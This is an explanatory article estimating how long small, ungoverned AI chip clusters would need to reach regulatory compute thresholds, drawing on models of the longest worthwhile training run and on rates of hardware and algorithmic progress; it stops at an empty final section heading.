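# Longer training runs on smaller ungoverned clusters and the limits of run duration

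## Training compute, chips and time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that have a fractional part. Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and an inspector can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Several laws and treaty proposals therefore set their limits in FLOP, and enforcement focuses on the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Some chips stay outside any such scheme. Their owner may have only a few hundred or a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands at a leading company, but can run them for years. How far can the extra time make up for having fewer chips?

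### What a training run does

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. A training run adjusts them. The software feeds in a batch of text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then measures the error, works out which way each parameter should move to shrink it, and moves each one slightly. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Developers call the long first phase, on general text, pre-training. Post-training is everything after it, such as the practice on problems that turns a raw model into one that can reason or use tools.

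Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Pre-training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and only those count in this estimate. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which also gives the parameter counts. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Based on the comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, an ordinary laptop would need roughly 300,000 years to do that much computation.

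Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into pieces that thousands of small arithmetic units can compute at once. AI chips consist mostly of such units. Many are called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, on the market since 2022, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. In a large run, each chip handles part of the text or part of the model, and the chips constantly exchange results over a fast network.

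### Hardware governance and the chips outside it

Hardware governance means controlling AI development through its chips, by tracking where they are and, in the stronger versions, monitoring or limiting what they do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several options. In the simplest, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none are removed. A more ambitious method locates a chip by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. A still more ambitious option seals a secure second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it can record samples of the AI chip's memory or restrict which other chips the AI chip may connect to. Scher and Thiergart estimate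 that adding such a processor to existing machines would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time needed for them to make up most of the world's stock.

Ungoverned chips are those that no registration, monitoring or built-in control covers. Some are older chips made before these mechanisms existed, and nobody can retrofit a chip without first finding it. Others come from countries that make their own chips and need not build a rival's controls into them. Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, already power a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Resellers and smugglers also supply chips to unregistered buyers through the grey market.

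Rules can also leave small holdings alone on purpose. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) exempts sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring. The paper argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which does not fall as the monitored stock grows, even though new chips will soon outnumber the old ones many times over.

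### The formula

Four quantities determine the training compute of a run:

C = N × peak speed × u × T

N is the number of chips. Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip can perform in the number format the run uses. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed used for useful training operations; the rest is lost while the chip waits for data from its own memory or results from other chips. T is the run duration in seconds of calendar time, from start to end.

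Real runs have varied widely in both N and T. The 2017 Transformer, the research model whose design most language models have followed since, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the figures for both runs. It was published by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps the main public record of training compute. Between the two runs, N grew 2,000-fold and T about 120-fold.

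The Llama run can also be used to check the formula. Sixteen thousand H100s, each performing 989 trillion FLOP a second without interruption, would perform 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. Epoch AI estimates from the model's size and the amount of training text that the run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilisation was about 46%.

N and T are interchangeable in the formula. A thousand chips running for 100 days use as many chip-hours as a hundred chips running for 1,000 days, so they perform the same number of operations and, at a flat hourly rate, cost the same to rent. Time is in one respect easier to add than chips, because the more chips share a run, the more data has to move between them each second. Epoch AI calculates that with present techniques, chips in a three-month run much beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP would spend more time moving data than computing. A longer run on the same chips does not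 face this limit, as long as the model fits in their memory.

Leading developers have nonetheless increased training compute mainly by adding chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited by Transformer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) still uses 100 days as the typical length of the largest training runs.

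### How long a small cluster needs

Rearranging the formula gives the duration, T = C / (N × peak speed × u). The table applies it to four cluster sizes, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Each chip then performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second.

| Number of H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
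|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

The table's rows and columns are based on thresholds that regulators have set or might set. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give figures, and would prohibit runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also limit computing speed, and would require licensing or monitoring above 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second and prohibit anything above 10^19 or 10^20. At 16-bit peak speed, 10^17 is almost exactly 100 H100s, 10^18 is 1,000 and 10^19 is 10,000. A limit on speed alone doesn't limit C, because a cluster just under it can reach any total in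 the table if it runs for long enough.

A thousand H100s reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 117 days, hardly longer than an ordinary frontier run. A hundred chips take 3.2 years, which is conceivable but far outside current practice, and 16 chips take 20 years, which no one would seriously plan for. Using a tenth as many chips makes the run ten times as long. Since an ordinary frontier run already lasts more than three months, perhaps only one such tenfold increase is possible before runs become impractically long.

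### Number formats and utilisation

Both assumptions behind the table are optimistic about speed. One is the number format, which is how many binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic less precise but faster. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so every duration in the table doubles with 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen chips then need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 chips need 234 days to reach 10^25.

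Training in 8 bits is established but not universal. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the computing costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed 16-bit arithmetic unless the developer had stated otherwise, and used the 8-bit figure for one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2.

A developer using coarser arithmetic could also argue that an 8-bit operation should count as only half an operation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would rule this out by having inspectors count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Switching to 8 bits would then shorten a run without reducing its official operation count.

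Scher and colleagues themselves call the combination of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation "realistic but optimistic". Utilisation ranges from 20% to 60% in Epoch AI's historical data on training runs. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections to memory and to other chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error practice that makes up much of post-training. With 16-bit arithmetic and 15% to 35% utilisation, 1,000 chips need between 11 months and a little over two years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 16 chips need between 6 and 13 years to reach 10^24.

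The assumptions about precision and utilization can offset each other. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of an H100's useful output could represent either 16-bit work at 50% utilization or 8-bit work at 25%. A small cluster also loses less time to traffic between chips, so it may use them more efficiently than a giant one. Still, the durations in the table are best read as what a skilled team could achieve when things go well, and runs two to four times as long would not be surprising.

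### Where actual models fall

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the amount in the table's middle column. At the table's settings, that would take 1,000 H100s just under four months and 100 H100s a little over three years. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about ten months on 100 H100s. GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in eight months.

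The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 1.6 years to match it, and a cluster of 1,000 would need 16 years. Larger runs may exist, because leading developers seldom publish their compute figures. For many closed models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when its researchers tried it on models whose compute they knew.

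Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability at this scale. Grok 4 used about fifty times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro is only about three to six months behind the best models of its time in reasoning. The ratio somewhat overstates the compute gap, because the DeepSeek figure of 9.7 × 10^24 leaves out post-training. Transformer also reports, citing Epoch AI's work, that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Whether a long run on few chips makes up for the missing hardware therefore depends a good deal on what it has to match.

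### Three meanings of "compensate"

One possible target is a fixed compute total, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can use the table directly to judge whether somebody could cross such a legal line. Any number of chips can reach any total eventually, but in practice the machines and money must last for the necessary number of years, and an illegal run must also stay secret for that long.

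The target may instead be a fixed capability, such as being able to give real help with a biological weapon. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate that Scher and Thiergart use. A small cluster therefore gets closer to the target in two ways over time, because it completes more operations while the number required falls. However, a run already under way cannot necessarily use methods invented after it started.

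The last and hardest target is to keep up with the moving frontier, either matching the best models of the day or staying within some distance of them. Scher and Thiergart distinguish this from reaching a fixed capability. Better algorithms help everyone with access to them, so at any given date the developer with the most compute probably still has the most capable model. This is the target that matters to a government worried about falling behind a secret project elsewhere, or to the project itself if it hopes to overtake.

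Longer runs on a cluster of fixed size fall behind the frontier. The cluster adds operations at a constant rate, while the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that growth continues, the frontier will be 13 times larger by the end of the 1.6 years that 10,000 H100s need to match Grok 4. Running them for another 1.6 years would double their total, while the frontier would grow 13-fold again. A cluster of 100 H100s repeating the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take three years to reach a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, which would be less than a seven-thousandth of what the largest run would use by then.

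The fivefold rate may overstate recent growth. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4, still the largest run on the public record, took only slightly more. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in late 2025 not to expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. A shortage of chips hardly explains the slowdown now. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Present networks would not allow all of it to work on a single run, but if they did, it would match Grok 4's compute in about four days at the table's settings.

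## Estimates of the longest worthwhile training run

The durations worked out so far assume that training starts at once, but a developer can also wait. Someone who wants a finished model three years from now could buy chips today and train for three years, or wait two years, buy faster chips and train for one. If chips and algorithms improve fast enough, the late starter ends up with the better model. Beyond some length, therefore, starting earlier makes the result worse. Published estimates of this length range from about six months to more than three years, depending mostly on what improves during the wait.

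### Waiting versus training

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. The developer chooses only when to spend the whole budget on chips, which then train one model until the deadline.

Waiting helps because price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys, keeps rising. Its continuous yearly growth rate, g_H, is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so growth of 32% a year is ln 1.32, or 0.28. After t years a dollar buys e^(g_H × t) times as much speed as it did at the outset. Suppose the deadline is at date D and the developer buys L years before it. Then

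compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(g_H × (D − L)) × L

where H₀ is price-performance at date zero. H₀ and D are the same whatever the developer decides, so only this part matters for the choice:

L × e^(−g_H × L)

The first factor is the gain from training longer, and the second is the loss from having bought older chips. Their product rises, peaks and then falls. Its slope is e^(−g_H × L) × (1 − g_H × L), which is zero when g_H × L equals 1. The optimal run length is therefore

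L = 1/g_H

The result also makes sense without calculus. At 32% a year, waiting one more month gets the developer chips that are about 2.3% faster for the same money, but leaves one month less for training. In a run lasting 43 months, or 3.6 years, that month is 2.3% of the training time, so the gain and the loss cancel out. The developer should wait only if the planned run is longer than that, because the lost month is then a smaller share of it.

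One of the article's examples has a budget of a billion dollars, a 2030 deadline and a 2022 starting point, when a dollar bought about 63 billion operations a second. By the formula, a developer who buys immediately and trains for eight years gets 1.6 × 10^28 operations at peak speed. One who waits until mid-2026 gets 2.5 × 10^28 in less than half the training time. Waiting until 2029 is too long, because the one remaining year of training yields only 1.4 × 10^28.

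The result doesn't depend on having a fixed deadline, which real developers seldom have. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a half-joking note by astronomers at the University of Arizona, reaches the same result by starting from a fixed amount of computation and looking for the way to finish it soonest. The astronomers assumed that the computing speed a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g equal to 26 months. A job that today's machines could do in less than 26 months finishes earliest if it starts now. A longer job should wait until new machines could do it in exactly 26 months. For example, someone facing 41 months of computing would finish about three months sooner by waiting a year to start.

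Sevilla and colleagues defend their deadline with an argument about competition. Many developers start runs at different times, and the largest new model in any quarter will come from whoever started closest to one optimal run length earlier. Developers who train for much longer or shorter get overtaken, whether or not they thought about the optimum. This argument is reasonable for companies at the frontier, but it has little bearing on someone who only wants to reach a fixed capability and doesn't mind being overtaken. The astronomers' version still applies to that person as long as better chips are for sale.

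### Algorithms, budgets and chips added mid-run

Chips are only part of what improves during a wait. Algorithms get better too, and the money available for training has been rising. The quantity to maximise is then effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the developer settles both the algorithms and the budget on the day the run starts, each simply adds its own growth rate to the exponent, and the optimum becomes

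L = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

where g_S is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_I that of investment.

Sevilla and colleagues took g_H = 0.28 from a study of GPU prices, in which price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. For algorithms they used 0.54, from a measurement on image-recognition models whose compute requirement fell 44-fold in seven years. The compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31. Subtracting the part due to better chips left 1.03 for investment, which means budgets were growing about 2.8-fold a year.

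| What improves during the wait | Can the developer add chips mid-run? | Optimal run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

The 6.5-month estimate was originally 2.5 months because of an error that Epoch AI corrected in 2023. The old number still appears in forum copies of the article and in the article's own conclusion.

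If a developer buys all its chips at once, a run that has already started cannot use later money, so a rising budget is a reason to wait. In the two cases with added chips, this reason disappears because the developer can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the half-trained model, and resume from it on a larger cluster. Suppose the developer delays by one month. The money it already has buys slightly better chips, but they train for one month less, as before. The money that arrives during that month would buy the same chips at the same time with or without the delay, and they would run until the same deadline, so it doesn't affect the decision. The formula therefore no longer includes g_I, and the answer returns to 1/g_H, or 3.6 years.

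Algorithms bring the budgets back in. The calculation treats the training method as fixed on the first day, so every chip added later has to use the old method as well. When budgets nearly triple each year, the later chips do a large share of the work. A delay that secures a better method therefore improves a much bigger total than the first batch of chips would produce alone. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with the derivation. If k stands for g_H + g_I, the optimum is the value of L that satisfies

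(1 + g_S/k) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/k²) × (e^(k × L) − 1) = 1

There is no closed-form solution, but the numerical solution is 10.2 months. Adding chips therefore lengthens the longest worthwhile run by less than four months if algorithms are improving, compared with almost three years if they are not.

### The 2025 update

The weakest of the 2022 inputs was the rate of algorithmic progress, which came from image recognition and which Sevilla and colleagues called their biggest uncertainty. In 2025 Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer data, using gains of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chips. The natural logarithms of these gains are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both inputs gave a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

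Epoch AI also examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time was growing by about 1.4x a year. On that trend, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so Epoch AI expected compute to grow more slowly once runs reached the limit, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

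The hardware input already needs revising. Using quarterly figures for 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI has since found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year after inflation, with a range of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, which over nine years also comes to 49% a year. Raising the input from 1.35x to 1.49x shortens the hardware-only optimum from 3.3 to 2.5 years. But the limit with algorithms included falls only from 8.6 to 8.0 months, because algorithms account for most of the total rate of improvement.

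The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. Emberson and Edelman put it between 2x and 6x a year. With hardware improving 1.35x a year, the optimal run length is just over 12 months at the low end and less than 6 months at the high end. The rate may have changed recently. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models after pre-training has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, though larger training runs may explain part of that.

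Another problem is that the 2025 update leaves out budgets. It does so because engineers can now add new chips to a run in progress, but the case added in 2026 implies that this removes the effect of budgets only if algorithms don't improve. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5x a year. With that figure and the update's own rates for chips and algorithms, DeLorenzo's equation gives an optimum of 6.4 months, about two months less than the published limit of 8.6 months. The difference is within the published interval, so it matters little for a company whose budget is growing that fast. For anyone with a flat budget, the published limit remains the better figure.

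### What a longer run loses

An optimum says nothing about the cost of missing it. Sevilla and colleagues don't calculate that cost, but it follows directly from their formula. Dividing L × e^(−g × L) by its value at the peak gives the relative yield:

relative yield = g × L × e^(1 − g × L)

This is the effective compute that a run of length L achieves by the deadline, as a share of what the same money could have achieved with the best starting date. It depends only on the ratio of L to the optimal run length.

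| Run length compared with the optimum | In months, if the optimum is 8.6 | Relative yield |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.1 | 53% |
| Half | 4.3 | 82% |
| Equal | 8.6 | 100% |
| One and a half times | 13 | 91% |
| Twice | 17 | 74% |
| Three times | 26 | 41% |
| Four times | 34 | 20% |

Results decline slowly when a run lasts longer than the estimated optimum of nine months. A developer who trains for 13 months loses only 9% of the best possible result, and one who trains for 17 months still gets about three quarters of it. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out sensible developers training for a year. Uncertainty in the inputs is another reason not to rule this out. If the true optimum is anywhere between 6.1 and 14.2 months, a 12-month run yields at least 75% of the maximum, and possibly 99%.

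A hundred H100s need 3.2 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the optimal run lasts 8.6 months, that run yields only about 14% of the effective compute that the same money would have produced by the same date if the owner had waited and then bought newer chips. This assumes the owner could have done so, which may not be true of someone with a fixed stock of ungoverned chips.

On this curve, a three-month run, the usual length at the frontier, yields only about two thirds of the maximum effective compute. Either developers are forgoing the other third, or they care about something that the formula omits.

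### How long runs actually last

Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, found that training times for all kinds of notable AI models had risen about 1.2x a year since 2010. The next table lists some runs up to mid-2025 from Epoch AI's data and adds three from 2026.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (plays a video game) | OpenAI | 2019 | 296 |
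| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 15 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 117 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | 2025 | 133 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 2026 | 33 |
| EngGPT2 (main phase) | Engineering | 2026 | 23 |
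| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 2026 | 40 |

Only OpenAI Five ran for longer than 8.6 months. Among language models, the longest runs belong to developers well behind the frontier. Falcon-180B took six months to use less than a fifth of the compute that GPT-4 used in three, and EXAONE 4.0 took over four months to use even less. Those developers seem to have trained for longer to make up for a shortage of chips, but only by a factor of about two. Run lengths for the largest models of 2023 to 2025 cluster tightly around 90 to 100 days.

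The small runs of 2026 were shorter still. VentureBeat reported that Arcee AI, a company of about 30 people, spent roughly $20 million on Trinity Large and finished pre-training in 33 days. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a main training phase of about 23 days on up to 512 A100 chips. The total was roughly six weeks, including long-context training, further training on a smaller cluster and post-training. Pluralis-8B ran from 14 May to 23 June on machines that members of the public connected over the internet, according to *Agora* (2026). All of these developers had far less hardware than a frontier company, but none tried to compensate by training for a year.

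Leading companies rarely disclose the length of their newest runs. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. This evidence is thin, but it doesn't fit the trend in the 2025 update. Frontier runs on course to reach 8.6 months in May 2027 should have been lasting more than seven months by the end of 2026. They now look unlikely to reach that length in 2027.

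If OpenAI had left the original GPT-4 cluster running for three years, it would have completed between 11 and 12 times the compute of GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, which means it could do the same amount of computation in about two weeks. Much of the gain came from spending more money, so it reflects the budget effect as much as better chips.

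### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

In 2023 the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group, compared the formula with real training runs. Researchers at Epoch AI mentored the project, and the results appeared as a forum post. The team started with 746 entries in Epoch AI's datasets, but most did not record a training time, and only 95 were usable for most of the analysis.

The longest of those runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That was within every limit except the strictest, which a newer estimate of algorithmic progress had lowered to 5.4 months. The estimates therefore held up fairly well as upper bounds, but they did badly at explaining how developers decide. If developers delayed their runs to get better chips, they should have been training on new ones, yet the average run used a GPU released two and a half years earlier, with about half the price-performance of the best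 available. Within a given year, longer runs should also have used worse chips, since developers would have had to buy them sooner. That pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four data points.

The project also found that longer runs delivered more compute per dollar of hardware, even among the largest and longest runs. This suggests that even those runs were shorter than optimal, which fits the two-thirds yield of a typical three-month run. However, the project calculated compute per dollar by multiplying price-performance by run length, which made some correlation inevitable and weakens the finding. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, gave more direct evidence. They said that researchers do not plan around future improvements in this way, because large jumps in hardware and algorithms are too hard to predict.

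The post concluded with more than 95% confidence that the formula did not describe past decisions, and with 85% confidence that it would not describe future ones. It still considered the limits plausible. Its own rough alternative, based on the longest runs to date, was a limit of about six months for any run before 2030. That limit is less convincing now that Epoch AI's fuller list shows OpenAI Five had already run for almost ten months by 2019.

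Jaime Sevilla later replied that run lengths had grown by about 30% a year over a decade, which would take a typical large run from 90 days to nine months by 2030. He largely accepted the description of how developers decide. He understood them to weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But he maintained that the argument gives a sound upper bound, and he expected a limit of around a year to hold roughly as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

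The two positions are compatible. Commercial pressure explains why runs last three months, and the formula explains why a developer free of that pressure would still gain little by going much beyond a year. The record of past runs offers hardware governance only limited reassurance, because nearly all of it comes from organisations that wanted to release a product or publish a paper. A secret project might want neither, and could accept a much longer run than any company has. The only remaining reason to keep the run shorter would be the prospect of better chips and algorithms, and because the formula's peak is flat, that prospect is a weak deterrent for the first year and a half.

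### Uneven progress and rented chips

The formula assumes that price-performance improves smoothly, but it has improved in jumps. Epoch AI found that it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were choosing H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over the market. With chips alone in the formula, the first rate gives an optimal run of 17 years and the second gives 17 months. The calculation is nearly useless for deciding when to buy, because in practice that depends on when the next generation arrives. A buyer gains a lot by waiting two months for a new generation, but almost nothing by waiting two months just after one has arrived.

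The Harvard project made this objection too. New chips come out every one to two years and most runs are shorter than that, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually doesn't give access to better chips. The objection matters much less once algorithms are included. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the optimal run lasts 10.4 months when hardware improves 6% a year and 6.7 months when it doubles every year. Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps, and a developer rarely knows when the next one will come. Sevilla and colleagues thought this uncertainty would make runs shorter, for the same reason that investors avoid tying up money for years when they cannot foresee the market.

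The formula assigns the full price of the chips to one training run, so a longer run gets more out of each purchase. Renting removes this advantage because the customer pays by the hour. A thousand dollars buys the same number of chip-hours whether the customer uses ten chips for a month or 300 for a day. The cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline, when prices are lowest, and rent as many chips as the training software can use at once. Sevilla and colleagues therefore say that their result does not apply to a renter who needs only a small share of the available capacity. Owners who can resell their chips or use them for something else after the run are in a similar position, because the run costs them only part of the purchase price.

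Arcee AI designed its Trinity Large model around a budget that covered just over 30 days of training on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that training on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, would probably have taken two to three months, and that by then competitors would have moved on to a new generation of models.

Renting and reselling chips both make the optimal training run shorter than the published limits, but only for developers with access to an open market. Owners of ungoverned chips are less likely to have that access. Large rental companies are among the easiest chip owners for a government to register, and replacing ungoverned chips with newer ones would require returning to the same grey market twice, once to sell and once to buy.

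## Algorithmic progress during a long run

A training run becomes outdated because it keeps the methods it started with while other developers find better ones. A cluster of 100 H100s needs 3.2 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then when the run ends, a newcomer could train an equally capable model with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take an identical cluster five weeks. This calculation assumes that the first run could adopt none of the new methods and that the newcomer had access to all of them. Neither assumption is quite true, and estimates of the rate of progress range from less than 2x a year to 60x.

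### What can change once a run has started

A developer has to settle the architecture, the layout of the model's calculations, on the first day, because parameters trained for one architecture are mostly useless in another. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, is nearly as hard to replace, because the model learns a separate set of numbers for each token and those numbers no longer fit if the tokens change. The model's size is also awkward to change, and some parts of the training recipe, such as the method for setting the parameters' starting values, apply only in the first hours of the run.

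Engineers can make other changes after a run has started. They can change the data mix at any point, though better text only improves later batches. They can adjust the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. They can also extend the context length, the amount of text the model takes into account at once, and usually do so late in the run because long passages take more compute to process. After the planned run ends, they can resume training on new text, which is called continued pre-training. Post-training comes last, so it can use methods that did not exist when the run began.

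The best-documented case of changes during a long run is OpenAI Five, a video-game system that trained for almost ten months. OpenAI's engineers altered the model and its inputs every couple of weeks without starting again, partly because the game kept changing. They then trained a second system from scratch with the final design. OpenAI reported in 2019 that this took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and that the new system went on to win 98% of its games against the original. The changes kept the first run going but did not give it the full benefit of the final design. Some of the first run's extra compute went to experiments that a developer with a settled method would avoid. A game-playing system may also be a poor guide to language models.

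Past progress in language models gives a rough idea of how much a half-trained model would have missed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023 over the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352x, which is 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up. Nobody could have added that gain to a half-trained LSTM. A better balance between model size and amount of text contributed another 3.7x, and a developer could have captured part of it mid-run by feeding an oversized model more text. However, the switch to the Transformer is the only one of its size since 2012. Most of the later design changes that the team tested were worth less than 2x each, so a Transformer run begun in 2018 would have become outdated much more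 slowly.

Post-training gains are easier to add, because an older model can receive them later if it is good enough to use them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey by Anson Ho, lists an estimate that a single post-training technique is usually worth 5x to 30x in training compute, and another that puts the first reasoning models at about 10x on some science and mathematics tests. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as 2019's GPT-2.

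A developer has no reason to delay a run for gains that can be added to the finished model. Suppose that half of a 3x yearly improvement, again on a logarithmic scale, were of this kind. Only the other half, 1.7x a year, would then make the run outdated, and the optimal run length from the 1/g formula would rise from 8.6 months to about 14. One half is only an illustration, but the calculation should clearly make some allowance for these gains.

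### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less compute a later method needs to match an earlier result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this measure to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. They trained a series of later networks, stopped each when it labelled pictures as accurately as AlexNet, and counted the operations used. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or 1.7x a year. The most efficient network needed 1/22 as many passes through the pictures as AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The result depends somewhat on when AlexNet's own training is counted as finished. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there.

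Retraining every old language model would cost far too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics instead. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with their size, amount of training text and error at predicting standard passages. They then fitted a formula in which both size and text count for more every year:

error = A / (P × e^(g_P × t))^α + B / (W × e^(g_W × t))^β

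P is the number of parameters, W the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The other values come from the fit. Compute is proportional to P times W, so the rate of algorithmic progress is the sum of the two growth rates, g_S = g_P + g_W. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or 2.8x a year, which is the source of the familiar 3x. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. According to Epoch AI, updated data has widened it to between 1.5x and 64x.

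Ho now concedes that the formula wrongly treats every developer at a given date as equally skilled, when some have better algorithms and data than others. If the skilled developers also have the most compute, the fit can misattribute progress. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

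### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

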